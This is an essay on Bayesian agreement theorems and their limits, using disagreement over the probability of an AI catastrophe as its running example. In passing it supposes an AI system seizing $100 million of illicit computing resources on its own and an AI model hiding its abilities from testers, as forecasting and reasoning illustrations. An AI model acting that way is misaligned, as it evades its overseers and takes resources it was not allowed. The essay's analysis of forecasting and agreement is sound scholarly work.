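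Ann's and Ben's evidence is more informative combined than separately, but the dialogue still uses all of it, because the probability Ann states depends on what she knows. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would give a less accurate probability here. A dangerous model is certain if there will be a catastrophe and has a one in three chance if there won't, so Ann's likelihood ratio is 3, and so is Ben's. Multiplying the prior odds of 1:3 by both ratios gives 9:3, or 75%, even though their combined evidence shows that the catastrophe will happen.

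Complements also affect when people want to speak. In some prediction markets, traders earn money by moving the forecast closer to the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck give a new proof of a result about these markets by the computer scientist Yiling Chen, Hanson and others. Traders whose evidence is conditionally independent have good reason to reveal it at once, before other people's evidence makes it less valuable, but they have good reason to wait if it is complementary in the way the fair coins are. With the two coins, the first person to speak earns nothing and the second earns the whole reward.

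### Learning to combine predictions

These theorems assume that both people know the right prior and never make a mistake in updating. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, drop both assumptions for people or computer programs that can practice. Two parties make predictions about a long series of cases. For each case, they see different information, take turns announcing and revising their predictions, and then learn what happened. One might be a doctor who can see how a patient looks and behaves, and the other an AI model trained on huge numbers of medical records.

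Each party has to learn from its record. If the doctor has predicted 40% in many cases where the model had just predicted 30%, no simple rule based on the doctor's own information should have done better in those cases. When both parties meet this standard, their final predictions will be about as accurate, on average, as the best rule of a chosen type, such as a weighted sum of everything the two parties can see.

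This works only if the rules meet a condition called weak learning. Whenever some rule that uses both parties' information beats a constant guess, some rule that uses only one party's information must also beat it, even if only slightly. Collina and colleagues prove that this condition is weaker than the corresponding version of the substitutes condition, and that weighted sums always satisfy it.

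They also prove that the two parties need a conversation and can't simply combine their first predictions. In a situation like the one in their proof, Ben has a thermometer with a large error, and Ann knows the size of the error but can't see the thermometer. At first, Ann can only guess the average temperature, so her opening prediction is always the same. Ben's reading is a poor guide because of the error. No formula that combines their opening predictions can recover the true temperature, but once Ben announces his, Ann can work out what he read and correct it.

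Collina and colleagues extend their result to a single conversation between two Bayesians who share a prior and round their posteriors. Whatever the prior is, the two Bayesians will end up about as accurate as the best weighted sum of their information if they talk for long enough. This can take a very long time, since they may need 64 times as many rounds to halve the maximum shortfall in accuracy.

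So rounding doesn't waste everything, but the result guarantees little when the best weighted sum is itself useless. In the two-coin puzzle, the best weighted sum of the two coin flips is 50% in every case, and Ann and Ben can match that without learning anything.

The version for parties who learn from practice could help forecasters with AI questions that resolve every few months, but not with the question of catastrophe itself.

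### Telling each other what you know

If a posterior dialogue is a slow and fragile way to convey evidence, people could describe the evidence instead. Wei Dai argues for this in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, a LessWrong post. Dai points out that two people who exchange posteriors still have to work out what the other has observed, and that one error can ruin the process, as it did when Ben mixed up the odds for 5 and 6. Dai finds it "wildly implausible" that people could convey everything they know this way, except in very simple situations.

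In the examples above, Ann could state her evidence as quickly as her probability. She could say "heads" or "six" instead of "50%" or "17.0%", and Ben wouldn't need a table to understand her.

Philosophers have a similar debate about how a group should form an opinion. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025) object to methods that combine only the members' probabilities, and propose an "evidence-first" method. In their example, Ahmed has seen a coin land heads in 30 of 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land heads in 3 of 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%. The average is also 30%, but it doesn't show how much evidence the group has.

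This matters as soon as the group learns something new. Suppose the group uses the overall share of heads as its estimate, and the next ten tosses all land heads. The estimate should rise to 65% if the 30% came from Beatrice's ten tosses alone, but only to 36% if it came from 110 separate tosses. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among the hundred that Ahmed saw, the group should count only 100 earlier tosses.

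Babic and colleagues' rule is to count all of the evidence, but only once. They show that this gives the same answer as averaging or as multiplying odds, in different situations, depending on what the members have seen. A group that has only its members' probabilities can't apply the rule directly, but can use it to check whether an answer is reasonable. For Abigail and Benjamin, 90% would be right if they saw the same flip and 98.8% if they saw different flips, but 80% would be wrong in either case.

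*Collective intelligence in science* proposes that experts who don't know how their information fits together should share that information along with their probabilities. Readers would then see both the group's conclusion and the facts it is based on, so they could disagree with the conclusion without guessing at the facts.

The main objection to sharing evidence is that it takes too long. Frongillo and colleagues imagine an expert on economic history and an expert on current monetary policy who want to forecast unemployment. They could tell each other everything they have learned, but it would take years. Some evidence is also hard to put into words, like a doctor's impression of a patient's mood. Collina and colleagues note that laws or contracts may prevent people from sharing data even when they are free to share predictions.

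To save time, people often compare probabilities first and discuss their evidence only if the probabilities differ. This focuses discussion on visible disagreements, but people who start with the same number don't compare evidence. Two people who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% may have read the same three papers, or one may know about the models and the other about the safeguards. They won't find out which unless one of them asks what the 10% is based on.

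## What the exchange achieves when the priors differ

People who share their evidence can each use everything the group knows, but they will agree only if they would draw the same conclusion from it. If their priors differ, sharing evidence can even increase their disagreement.

### Two people change places

In this constructed example, Ann and Ben no longer share a prior. Ann's prior probability of an AI catastrophe is 1%, and her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. Ben's prior is 30%, and his evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, so it counts against a catastrophe. Their evidence is conditionally independent, and each would accept the other's likelihood ratio if told it.

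Ann's odds: 1:99 × 4 = 4:99, or 3.9%

Ben's odds: 3:7 × 1/2 = 3:14, or 17.6%

They are 14 percentage points apart. They then follow Salamon and Rayhawk's advice and trade likelihood ratios. Their combined evidence has a ratio of 4 × 1/2 = 2, so Ann moves to odds of 2:99, or 2.0%, and Ben moves to 6:7, or 46.2%. Although neither has made a mistake, they are now 44 points apart.

Ann's evidence had raised a low prior and Ben's had lowered a high one, which hid most of the difference between them. Once they have the same evidence, only the priors still separate them. Ben's odds are about 42 times Ann's, as they were before either of them saw anything:

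(6/7) ÷ (2/99) = (3/7) ÷ (1/99) ≈ 42

Exchanging posteriors would have worked just as well if Ann and Ben had known each other's priors. They would again have finished at 2.0% and 46.2%, and both numbers would have been common knowledge. This doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem, because the theorem assumes a common prior and theirs differ.

The exchange goes wrong if each assumes that the other shares their prior. Ann hears 17.6% and supposes that Ben started at 1%, as she did. She infers that his evidence has a likelihood ratio of (3/14) ÷ (1/99), or about 21, in favor of catastrophe, when it counts against catastrophe. She raises her probability to 46.2%. Ben hears 3.9%, supposes that Ann started at 30%, and infers that her evidence counts against catastrophe by more than ten to one. He lowers his probability to 2.0%.

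| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1% | 30% |
| After their own evidence | 3.9% | 17.6% |
| After trading likelihood ratios | 2.0% | 46.2% |
| After trading posteriors, each wrongly assuming a shared prior | 46.2% | 2.0% |

They have exchanged places exactly. Ann multiplied their posterior odds together and divided by her own prior odds, which removed her prior and left Ben's. Ben did the reverse. If they announce their probabilities again, both will notice that something is wrong. Ann expected Ben to be at 46.2% too, but she can't tell from his 2.0% whether he has a different prior, misheard her or made an error.

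More evidence would bring their percentages together if it pointed strongly one way:

| Combined likelihood ratio | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 46.2% |
| 15 | 13.2% | 86.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 99.98% |

Ben's odds are 42 times Ann's in every row. Moderate evidence can widen the gap between their percentages, and only very strong evidence makes that gap unimportant.

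So by exchanging likelihood ratios, Ann and Ben can trace their disagreement to their priors, but they can't remove it. They should now stop arguing about the evidence they have just traded and ask what their priors rest on. Ann may have reached 1% by looking at how earlier technologies turned out, in which case she can give Ben a likelihood ratio for that too. But they will eventually run out of evidence to trade, and economists and philosophers dispute whether two rational people could still differ at that point.

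### Harsanyi's doctrine and its critics

The economist John Harsanyi thought they could not. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he called a game consistent if all the players' beliefs could have come from a single probability distribution, updated on what each player had learned. He recommended treating games as consistent unless there was a special reason not to.

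Harsanyi assumed a common prior partly for convenience, according to Hédoin's *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (2016). But Harsanyi also believed that rational people with the same information would agree. He suggested rules for choosing a prior, such as preferring simple hypotheses and giving equal probabilities to possibilities that one has no reason to tell apart.

The second rule would not settle much between Ann and Ben. It gives catastrophe a probability of 50% if the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", but 10% if Ann lists ten ways the century might go and one is a catastrophe. Hédoin raises a further problem. What people do depends on what they believe, so Ann shouldn't use Harsanyi's rules to predict people who don't follow them. This problem applies to an AI catastrophe, which depends partly on what companies and governments decide.

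Aumann remarked in 1976 that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's doctrine, because people who respect each other's opinions openly disagree about probabilities. He didn't think the evidence was conclusive, since they might suspect each other of bias.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, argued that if common priors would make public disagreement impossible, a theory that assumes them will fail to explain something important about the world. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* replies that disagreement among scientists or jurors may show only that they lack common knowledge of which prior they share. So disagreement alone can't refute common priors, though this reply gives no reason to believe in them.

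Morris also asked why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities, when the standard theory of rational choice derives both from the individual's choices. One common answer is that economists could explain anything if they could choose each person's prior. Hédoin finds this unconvincing because economists could explain just as much by choosing each person's tastes. He adds that assuming common priors leads to the false prediction that investors will not trade merely because they disagree about what a share is worth, since each would learn from the other's willingness to trade.

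In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul distinguishes two ways to interpret a prior. On the first, people held the prior at some earlier time and then received different information, so it is a strong claim that they all started with the same one. On the second, there was no earlier time, and theorists use the prior only to represent what people currently believe about the world and about each other. Gul argues that the assumption of a common prior has no clear meaning on this second reading. His objection applies well to AI, because few people can point to a moment when they knew nothing about the subject but already had a probability of catastrophe.

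Aumann replied that the earlier stage could be hypothetical, as many situations in axiomatic arguments are. He proved that if people with the same information always have the same probabilities, and update them by Bayes's rule, they have a common prior. Hédoin considers this argument nearly circular, because the first condition informally states what Aumann set out to defend.

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, also defends common priors by allowing "information" to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup. This makes common priors easier to believe in but harder to use, because Ann can't tell Ben the likelihood ratio of her upbringing. It also means that some differences in outlook aren't justified. If Ann was born with a gene for optimism that is equally common whether AI turns out well or badly, the gene has a likelihood ratio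 of 1 as evidence about AI, and she should not be more optimistic than Ben because of it.

### Hanson on the origins of priors

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson 2006) develops a similar idea into an argument for common priors. The argument bears on Cowen and Hanson's charge that most lasting disagreements are dishonest, a charge that left open which differences in priors are rational.

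Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and then learn that an experimenter altered your brain to give you an odd belief. Keeping the belief would seem irrational. Hanson concludes that it matters where people think their priors came from. Standard models can't represent such thoughts, because in them everyone's prior is common knowledge from the start.

He therefore imagines an earlier stage at which Ann doesn't yet know what prior she will get. At that stage she has a "pre-prior", which covers both the world and the priors that nature might hand out. Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that her actual prior should be what she would get by updating her pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. For Ann, this means:

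pre-prior probability of catastrophe, given that Ann got 1% and Ben got 30% = 1%

pre-prior probability of catastrophe, given that Ann got 30% and Ben got 1% = 30%

Now suppose Ann thinks that she and Ben got their priors by a genetic lottery that had nothing to do with AI. Then the lottery's outcome should not affect the probability of catastrophe, so the two lines should give the same number. They don't, so Ann can't consistently hold all of these beliefs. If she keeps her 1%, she has to believe that a catastrophe would be thirty times as likely if the lottery had gone the other way.

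She must also believe that, once she knows her own prior, Ben's tells her nothing more about the danger. Ben must believe the same about hers. Hanson points out that ordinary genetics gives neither of them any support, since siblings draw their genes from their parents under the same rules. He says much the same about culture. Children may pick up attitudes by copying different adults, but standard theories don't suggest that some children are luckier in copying the adults who are right. (If some children do learn more from what they see, Hanson counts that as a difference in information.)

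This gives Ann and Ben something to discuss after they have traded their evidence. Ann can ask whether she would have started at 30% if she had grown up with Ben's teachers and friends. If so, she needs a reason to think that her own teachers and friends were a better guide to AI. Whether they were is a factual question, and other people can have evidence on it.

She can't work out from the argument what number to move to, because Hanson allows people to have different pre-priors. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who is certain that she could never have had any other prior, since the second line would then describe something impossible. Anyone who knows how much upbringing shapes opinions would find that certainty hard to defend.

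A more serious objection is to the condition itself. Ann can assess the origins of her prior only by using beliefs she already has, and since every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, she might reasonably stop at her prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", but accepts that it would strongly support common priors if it were right. Few researchers have taken up the argument. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson writes that journals rejected the paper eight times and that it had 17 citations twelve years after publication.

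The flea example seems to me the strongest part of the case, because most people would give up the belief. But it involves a process that someone designed to produce false beliefs. Ann's upbringing may have been an unreliable guide to AI without being as unreliable as that process, and Ben's may have been no better than hers.

### How far apart people can stay

If Ann and Ben can't agree on a prior, the difference between their priors may still limit how far they can disagree. Hellman (2013), in *Almost common priors*, proves a version of Aumann's theorem for this case. For each person, he considers every prior that could have led to their current beliefs. He then picks the two priors, one for each person, that are closest together. The "prior distance" is the most that these two differ on the probability of any event. If two people's posteriors for a claim are common knowledge, and everything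 that is common knowledge between them has been taken into account, the posteriors can differ by no more than this distance:

|Ann's posterior − Ben's posterior| ≤ prior distance

When the distance is zero, they have a common prior in the relevant sense and this becomes Aumann's theorem.

The priors that people actually started with may be much further apart. One of Hellman's examples has eight possible states, numbered 1 to 8. One person's prior gives states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. The other person's prior gives states 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and states 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each.

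The first person then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each now considers all the states in their cell equally likely. These are the same beliefs they would hold if both had started by giving every state a probability of 1/8. Their prior distance is therefore zero, and they can't have a commonly known disagreement about any event, even though they began with different priors.

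This partly answers Gul, because it requires no earlier stage. Hellman also describes a test that uses only current beliefs. People's beliefs fit a common prior exactly when no bet exists that all of them would expect to profit from in every state. Ann and Ben fail this test after sharing evidence. Ben would pay up to $46 for a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, and Ann would sell it for anything above $2. At $24, each would expect to gain about $22, assuming Ben could collect after a catastrophe.

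Ann and Ben have no private information left, so only one pair of probabilities for catastrophe fits their beliefs. The bound is therefore exactly the 44 points by which they disagree, and they learn nothing new from it.

Ann and Ben went from 29 points apart in their original priors to 44, so the initial gap did not limit their later disagreement. Hellman proves that further information can never increase the prior distance. But that result concerns all the possible states together, including those in which the evidence would have brought Ann and Ben closer, so their disagreement can still grow in the state they are actually in.

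Rare evidence can have a much larger effect. Suppose two people agree about everything except what to believe if some one-in-a-million event happens. In that case, one would put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and the other at 99%. Their priors differ by at most one in a million on any event, but if they both see the rare event happen, they will be 98 percentage points apart on the chance of catastrophe.

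In *Agreeing to Disagree with Lexicographic Prior Beliefs*, Bach and Perea give each person a ranked list of priors, where later priors matter when earlier ones leave a question open. They prove that a slight difference anywhere between two people's lists can be enough for completely opposed posteriors that are common knowledge. People who agree about ordinary technologies may therefore have no reason to expect agreement about machines more capable than any they have seen.

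Exact common priors are also a special case. Hellman and Samet, in *How Common Are Common Priors?*, show that unless people's information partitions have a particular structure, the beliefs that fit a common prior are "nowhere dense" among all possible beliefs. Roughly, a tiny change can turn beliefs that fit a common prior into beliefs that don't, and small enough further changes won't make them fit again. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis dismissed the puzzle of the two fair coins because it depended on an exact coincidence. By a similar standard, a shared prior is also a coincidence unless something like Harsanyi's doctrine explains it.

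### When both views predict the same evidence

Very strong evidence would make Ann's and Ben's priors unimportant. According to an argument made online in 2026, people shouldn't expect such evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe.

Astronomers who disagree about whether an asteroid will hit the Earth can keep tracking it. Their theories of orbits predict different positions for it next week, so their estimates converge long before any impact. But people who disagree about AI catastrophe hold different theories of what would cause one, and these theories may predict the same events right up to the catastrophe. In that case the likelihood ratio between the theories is close to 1, and everyone's posterior stays close to their prior.

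For example, suppose that a year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if one is eventually coming and 100% if not. Each quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99. Ten quiet years would lower Ben's probability from 46.2% to 43.7% and Ann's from 2.0% to 1.8%.

On this argument, people also can't settle their priors by preferring the simpler theory, as Harsanyi suggested they could. An ideal reasoner might measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and halve the theory's prior odds for every extra bit. But that length depends on the programming language. A language with a short word for "deceptive AI" shortens the descriptions of some disasters, and one with a short word for "stable institutions" does the same for safe outcomes. The length of the program needed to translate between the languages limits how much the choice of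 language can change the odds, but that limit may be large. Ann's and Ben's odds differ by a factor of 42, and a difference of less than six bits in program length would account for that.

New evidence may even move people's probabilities further apart if they interpret it differently. *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* borrows an example from physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which a Mr. N goes on television to claim that a common drug is unsafe. Two viewers had both been 90% sure that it was safe. Suppose both think Mr. N would certainly make the claim if the drug were unsafe. One thinks there is only a 1% chance he would make it about a safe drug, while the other, who considers him a sensationalist, puts that chance at 99%. The first viewer's confidence that the drug is safe drops to 8%, and the second's stays at 90%.

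The two viewers had the same prior for the drug's safety, so their disagreement comes from different likelihood ratios, which depend on what they already believed about Mr. N. The common prior assumption covers such beliefs too, and Ann and Ben avoided the problem only because, by stipulation, they accepted each other's ratios. Likewise, if an AI model finds thousands of security flaws, one person may see a dangerous capability and another a useful tool for defense. According to the 2026 argument, the gap between two such people may rise and fall for a very long time instead of closing.

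One critic objected that a catastrophe can be unprecedented and still predictable. If the inhabitants of a planet that no meteor had ever hit saw one the size of the Moon heading toward them, they could use physics to work out what would happen. The argument's author agreed, but replied that the inhabitants would already understand how meteors behave, whereas people disagree about the mechanism in the case of AI.

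The critic also objected that much relevant evidence already exists, since people who argue about AI doom appeal to checkable claims about algorithms, economics and politics. The critic argued that an ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could resolve the debate, perhaps by simulating a million civilizations atom by atom. The author answered that unlimited computing power can't replace evidence that distinguishes between the theories, since the reasoner would still have to know which laws to simulate.

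The author's reply answers the simulation but not the critic's main point. Evidence can't decide between two theories that predict it equally well, but the author assumes that theories of AI are like this, and the mathematics doesn't establish it. The author allows that the theories differ in some of their predictions, and suggests that people can revise the parts that fail while keeping their view of catastrophe. But revising a theory afterwards doesn't undo the failure. If one theory gave a safety test's result a 90% chance and another gave it 30%, the result favors the first by three to one, even if supporters of the second can explain it later. The author's argument is convincing about quiet years but much less so about experiments on how AI models behave.

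It proposes looking for events that both sides expect to come before a catastrophe, and agreeing in advance on what they would mean. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million worth of illicit computing resources on its own. Suppose Ann and Ben agree that this has a 50% chance of happening by some date if a catastrophe is coming and 5% if not. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 10, and Ann's probability of catastrophe becomes 17% and Ben's 90%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 50/95, or about 0.53, and their probabilities become 1% and 31%.

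A single test would leave Ann and Ben far apart whatever the result. But if they agreed on ten such events, all conditionally independent, and none happened, Ann's probability would fall to 0.003% and Ben's to 0.14%. They would have to agree on the likelihood ratios before the date arrived, because afterwards each could claim to have expected the result.

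## How long agreement takes and what it demands of the speakers

If Ann and Ben share a prior, a posterior dialogue will bring them to the same number, but it may take many announcements. The limit given earlier grows with the amount they know and can run to millions. Aaronson found a much lower limit for people who are content to agree approximately.

### A limit that ignores how much people know

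The limit depends on two numbers that Ann and Ben choose. One is ε, how far apart they may be and still count as agreeing. The other is δ, the chance of missing that target that they will put up with. If they take turns announcing their posteriors, they will be within ε of each other, except with probability δ, after at most this many announcements:

1 / (δε²)

For the speakers to agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75%, 64 announcements are enough, whether they know twenty facts each or twenty million.

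The proof keeps track of the average square of their estimates, taken over all the states that could have occurred. Suppose Ann has just announced the number a. Over all the states in which she would have said this, Ben's new estimates average exactly a, which is also why Hanson found that rational disagreement is unpredictable. But Ben's estimates, b, are scattered around a, and scatter raises the average square:

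average of b² = a² + average of (b − a)²

Each announcement raises the average squared probability by the average squared gap between the speaker's stated probability and the listener's updated one. If the two still differ by more than ε with probability above δ, the rise is more than δε². Because probabilities never exceed 1, neither does their average square, so a rise of that size can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

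Aumann's four-state example shows the method at work. The states are equally likely, and the claim is that the state is a or d:

| Announcement | Estimate in a, b, c and d | Average square | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's first | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 6/24 | |
| Ben's first | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 | 8/24 | 2/24 |
| Ann's second | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 9/24 | 1/24 |
| Ben's second | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 1 | 9/24 | 0 |

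A little more algebra tightens the limit. The square of a probability is never larger than the probability, so the average square can't rise above the prior, p. It also can't start below p². The total rise is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4, so 16 announcements are enough where Aaronson's formula gives 64.

| Agree within | With probability | Aaronson's limit | Limit if the prior is 50% | Limit if the prior is 1% |
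|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 75% | 64 | 16 | 1 |
| 5 points | 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| 1 point | 95% | 200,000 | 50,000 | 1,980 |

These are worst cases, and most conversations should be far shorter. But nobody could rely on the bottom row in an afternoon's discussion.

Aaronson shows that Ann and Ben don't have to announce exact numbers. Both can work out what an outsider would estimate if she shared their prior and had heard the whole conversation, and they need only say whether their own estimates are higher than hers, lower, or about the same. As ε and δ shrink, the limit on messages grows in the same way as it does with exact numbers, but his proof, which he didn't try to make efficient, allows about 197,000 messages instead of 64. For a larger group whose members talk only to their neighbors, the limit grows in proportion to the number of people and to the square of the number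 of links between the two who are farthest apart.

The probability in the theorem comes from the speakers' shared prior, so both people begin the conversation expecting to end up close together. If their prior is badly wrong, the true state may be one that both had almost dismissed, and they may need far longer. Aaronson points out that people in real arguments seldom expect to convince anyone or to be convinced. He also thinks that even the loose target of 25 points would be a great achievement, and that the world would be "a remarkably different place" if any two people could get that close on sea-level rise after an hour's talk, three times out of four.

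### Slow conversations and hard sums

Aaronson also constructed a case in which announcing posteriors is nearly as slow as his limit allows. It works like a card game. Ann and Ben hold 75 cards each, and each card is equally likely to show a plus or a minus. They see only their own cards. They lay them face down in a line, alternating, with Ann's first card at the front. The cards determine the chance of some event. It starts at 50%, and it goes up two points if the first card is a plus or down two points if it is a minus. Then it goes up two points for each pair of neighboring cards that match and down two points for each pair that differ. (A total below 0% counts as 0%, and one above 100% counts as 100%.)

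Ann opens with about 52% or 48%, which reveals her first card. Ben compares it with his own first card and moves about two points away from her. His announcement reveals that card, and Ann compares it with her second one and moves two points away from him. Each announcement resolves one difference but leads to a new one, and this continues for about 150 announcements. If they had read out their cards instead, each would have needed one message of 75 signs.

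If the steps are ten times smaller, such a game can last about a hundred times as long before the chance is likely to reach 0% or 100%. Aaronson's limit also grows a hundredfold when ε is ten times smaller.

The speakers must also work out what each number means. Aaronson asked whether people with limited computing power could imitate two ideal Bayesians so well that a referee who saw all their evidence couldn't tell the difference. In his method, Ann imagines many things Ben might have seen. For each, she imagines many things Ben would then think she might have seen, and she adds another layer for every announcement still to come. Both speakers add a little random noise to their announcements, because otherwise a tiny error could make Ann send a different message.

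The number of steps doesn't depend on how much Ann and Ben know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). To agree within 50 percentage points half of the time, they would need more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ steps, a number with over 11,000 digits. Either of them could meet that target without any calculation by always saying 50%, because every probability is within 50 points of that.

Aaronson expects better methods to need less computation. He adds that people can probably guess directly, to some extent, what would have led someone to say "90%", an ability his method doesn't assume. He concludes that the main obstacle to agreement is the lack of a common prior, rather than communication or computation. In his example, Julius Caesar thinks he is in little danger on the Ides of March because someone who thought otherwise would not be Caesar.

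He makes a much stronger case that people could do the talking than that they could do the computing. They could feasibly exchange sixty-four announcements. But a limit on computation with 11,000 digits shows only that the effort stops growing once people know enough, and that effort may still be more than anyone could ever make.

### What counts as agreement about a rare catastrophe

Two people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 20% already agree within 25 percentage points, so by that standard they need no discussion. These are the figures for skeptical and worried forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study. In odds, they are 1:832 and 1:4, a difference of a factor of about 208.

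The other number, δ, is also a problem when the event in question is unlikely. Suppose Ann and Ben share a prior of 1% for a catastrophe. The states in which one is coming then have a total probability of only 1%, so an agreement that holds "with probability 95%" could fail in all of them.

A measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is more sensitive to small probabilities. It is the average penalty for using the probability q when the right one is p, if forecasters lose points according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. In bits, it is

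p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The table treats the first number in each pair as the right one:

| Two probabilities | Squared gap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
| 20% and 0.12% | 0.04 | 1.22 bits |
| 1% and 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 | 0.25 bits |
| 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹² | 0.00001 bits |

The first two pairs are equally far apart by squared gap, but the second is ten times as far apart by KL divergence.

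Frongillo and colleagues prove that people can reach agreement by this stricter measure as well, in a number of messages that still doesn't depend on how much they know. Aaronson's own proof works only for squared gaps, so they change his protocol. The speakers still say "low", "medium" or "high" compared with the outsider's estimate, but the cutoffs now depend on the measure. The result covers a whole family of measures, called Bregman divergences, to which both squared distance and KL divergence belong. (Whether the agreed number is also the pooled posterior still depends on the substitutes condition.)

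If the speakers announce exact posteriors, Aaronson's argument applies directly, with the average uncertainty in bits replacing the average square. Each announcement lowers that uncertainty by the average KL divergence between the listener's new estimate and the speaker's number. A claim with a prior of 1% starts with only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, so Ann and Ben's average divergence will fall to 0.001 bits by the 81st announcement at the latest.

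As the last row of the table shows, KL divergence still treats one in a million and one in ten billion as almost the same, because events this rare hardly affect anyone's average score. The factor of 10,000 between them matters to someone deciding whether a precaution is worth its price, who would do better to compare odds.

### What the speakers must know about each other

Besides knowing what evidence would have led the speaker to each number, the listener has to know that she updates correctly and reports honestly. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, shows how much rests on this. He picks out four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but that the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge that:

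1. one particular prior is the prior they share,
2. both people update on it by Bayes's rule,
3. anyone who knows something also knows that she knows it,
4. both people update only on things that are true.

Weakening any one of these assumptions allows two people to disagree openly and permanently. In nearly all of Lederman's examples, the two people share a prior, update correctly and have only true evidence, but they lack common knowledge of one of these facts.

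The assumption about updating is the easiest to illustrate. Someone rolls a fair die and gets a 1. Ann learns only whether the roll is 1–2 or 3–6, and Ben learns only whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. Each then gives a probability for the claim that the roll is a 1 or a 6. Ann says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3, and both are correct given what they know.

If Ben could rely on Ann's arithmetic, he would infer from her 1/2 that the roll was a 1 or a 2, because on any higher roll she should say 1/4. He would then move to 1/2 too. But suppose that on a higher roll Ann would have made a mistake and also said 1/2. Then Ben learns nothing from her number. She learns nothing from his either, since he would say 1/3 on any roll. They stay at 1/2 and 1/3 however long they talk, although neither has made an error.

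Dishonesty would have the same effect. If Ann would have said 1/2 on a higher roll to frighten Ben, he can't learn from her 1/2 even when she means it.

These are extreme cases, because Ben is certain how Ann would have gone wrong. If he thought there was only a 10% chance that she makes this mistake, he would raise his probability to 48%, or to 40% if he thought the chance was 50%. So slight doubts about the speaker leave only a slight disagreement, as Cowen and Hanson argued.

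The assumption about the prior fails in a similar way. In another of Lederman's examples, again restated with a die, Ann learns whether the roll is 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, and Ben learns whether it is 1–3 or 4–6. Each states a probability that the roll is even, and the actual roll is again a 1. Both consider the die fair, but on a roll of 4 or more, Ben would have had a different prior, with a probability of 4/9 for the 5 and 1/9 for every other number. Ann therefore says 1/2 and Ben says 1/3 on every roll, so neither can learn anything from the other's answer.

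Ben's prior depends on how the die lands, which may seem odd. Lederman defends this by arguing that the right prior might depend on facts about the world, such as the laws of physics, that even rational people don't know. In another example, it is common knowledge that the two people have the same prior, but not which prior it is, and their probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/2.

The third assumption fails when someone's perception is blurred. Experimenters pick one of eight cases at random. In six of them, they show Clarisse a rectangle from a distance, and she can't detect differences of less than 0.6 cm. In the other two, they add a card that narrows the possibilities to two particular rectangles. If the rectangle is 10 by 10 cm, she can't rule out 10.5 by 10.5. If it is 10.5 by 10.5, she can't rule out 10 by 10, 10 by 11 or 11 by 10.5. Clarisse and Walter each give a probability that the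 experimenters picked one of the five cases Lederman counts as extreme. In each of the eight cases, exactly half of the possibilities Clarisse can't rule out are extreme, so she always says 1/2. Walter sees nothing, so he says 5/8.

Aumann's theorem doesn't rule this out, even though both numbers are common knowledge. His proof adds up the cells of each person's partition, but Clarisse's possibilities overlap instead of forming separate cells, so adding them up counts the rectangles in the middle more than once. In the earlier comparison with a school, it is as if some pupils belonged to several classes.

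For the fourth assumption, suppose that Ann reads a true report that an AI model has hidden its abilities from testers, and is now 100% sure that it has. She would have believed a false report just as readily. Ben hasn't read the report, and his probability is 50%. He knows that Ann would be certain whether or not the report was true, so her certainty gives him no reason to change his probability.

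Most of these standoffs depend on an exact coincidence. If Ann's mistake on a higher roll would have led her to say 49%, her 50% would have revealed the roll. So the examples don't show that such disagreements are common. But the listener can't learn from the conversation alone what the speaker would have said in cases that never arose.

### Track records in place of rationality

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a condition on how often each party's predictions come true, which people can observe more easily. In both this paper and *Collaborative Prediction*, a later paper by an overlapping team, a doctor and an AI model discuss one patient after another and learn each time what was wrong with the patient.

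Among all the patients for whom the model said 30% and the doctor then answered 50%, half should turn out to have the disease. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, in every round, and for the model's answers to the doctor. An ideal Bayesian would meet this condition automatically, but it is much weaker than Bayesian rationality. The doctor has to be right on average given the last number she heard, but she doesn't have to make full use of everything said so far, and neither party needs a prior, shared or otherwise.

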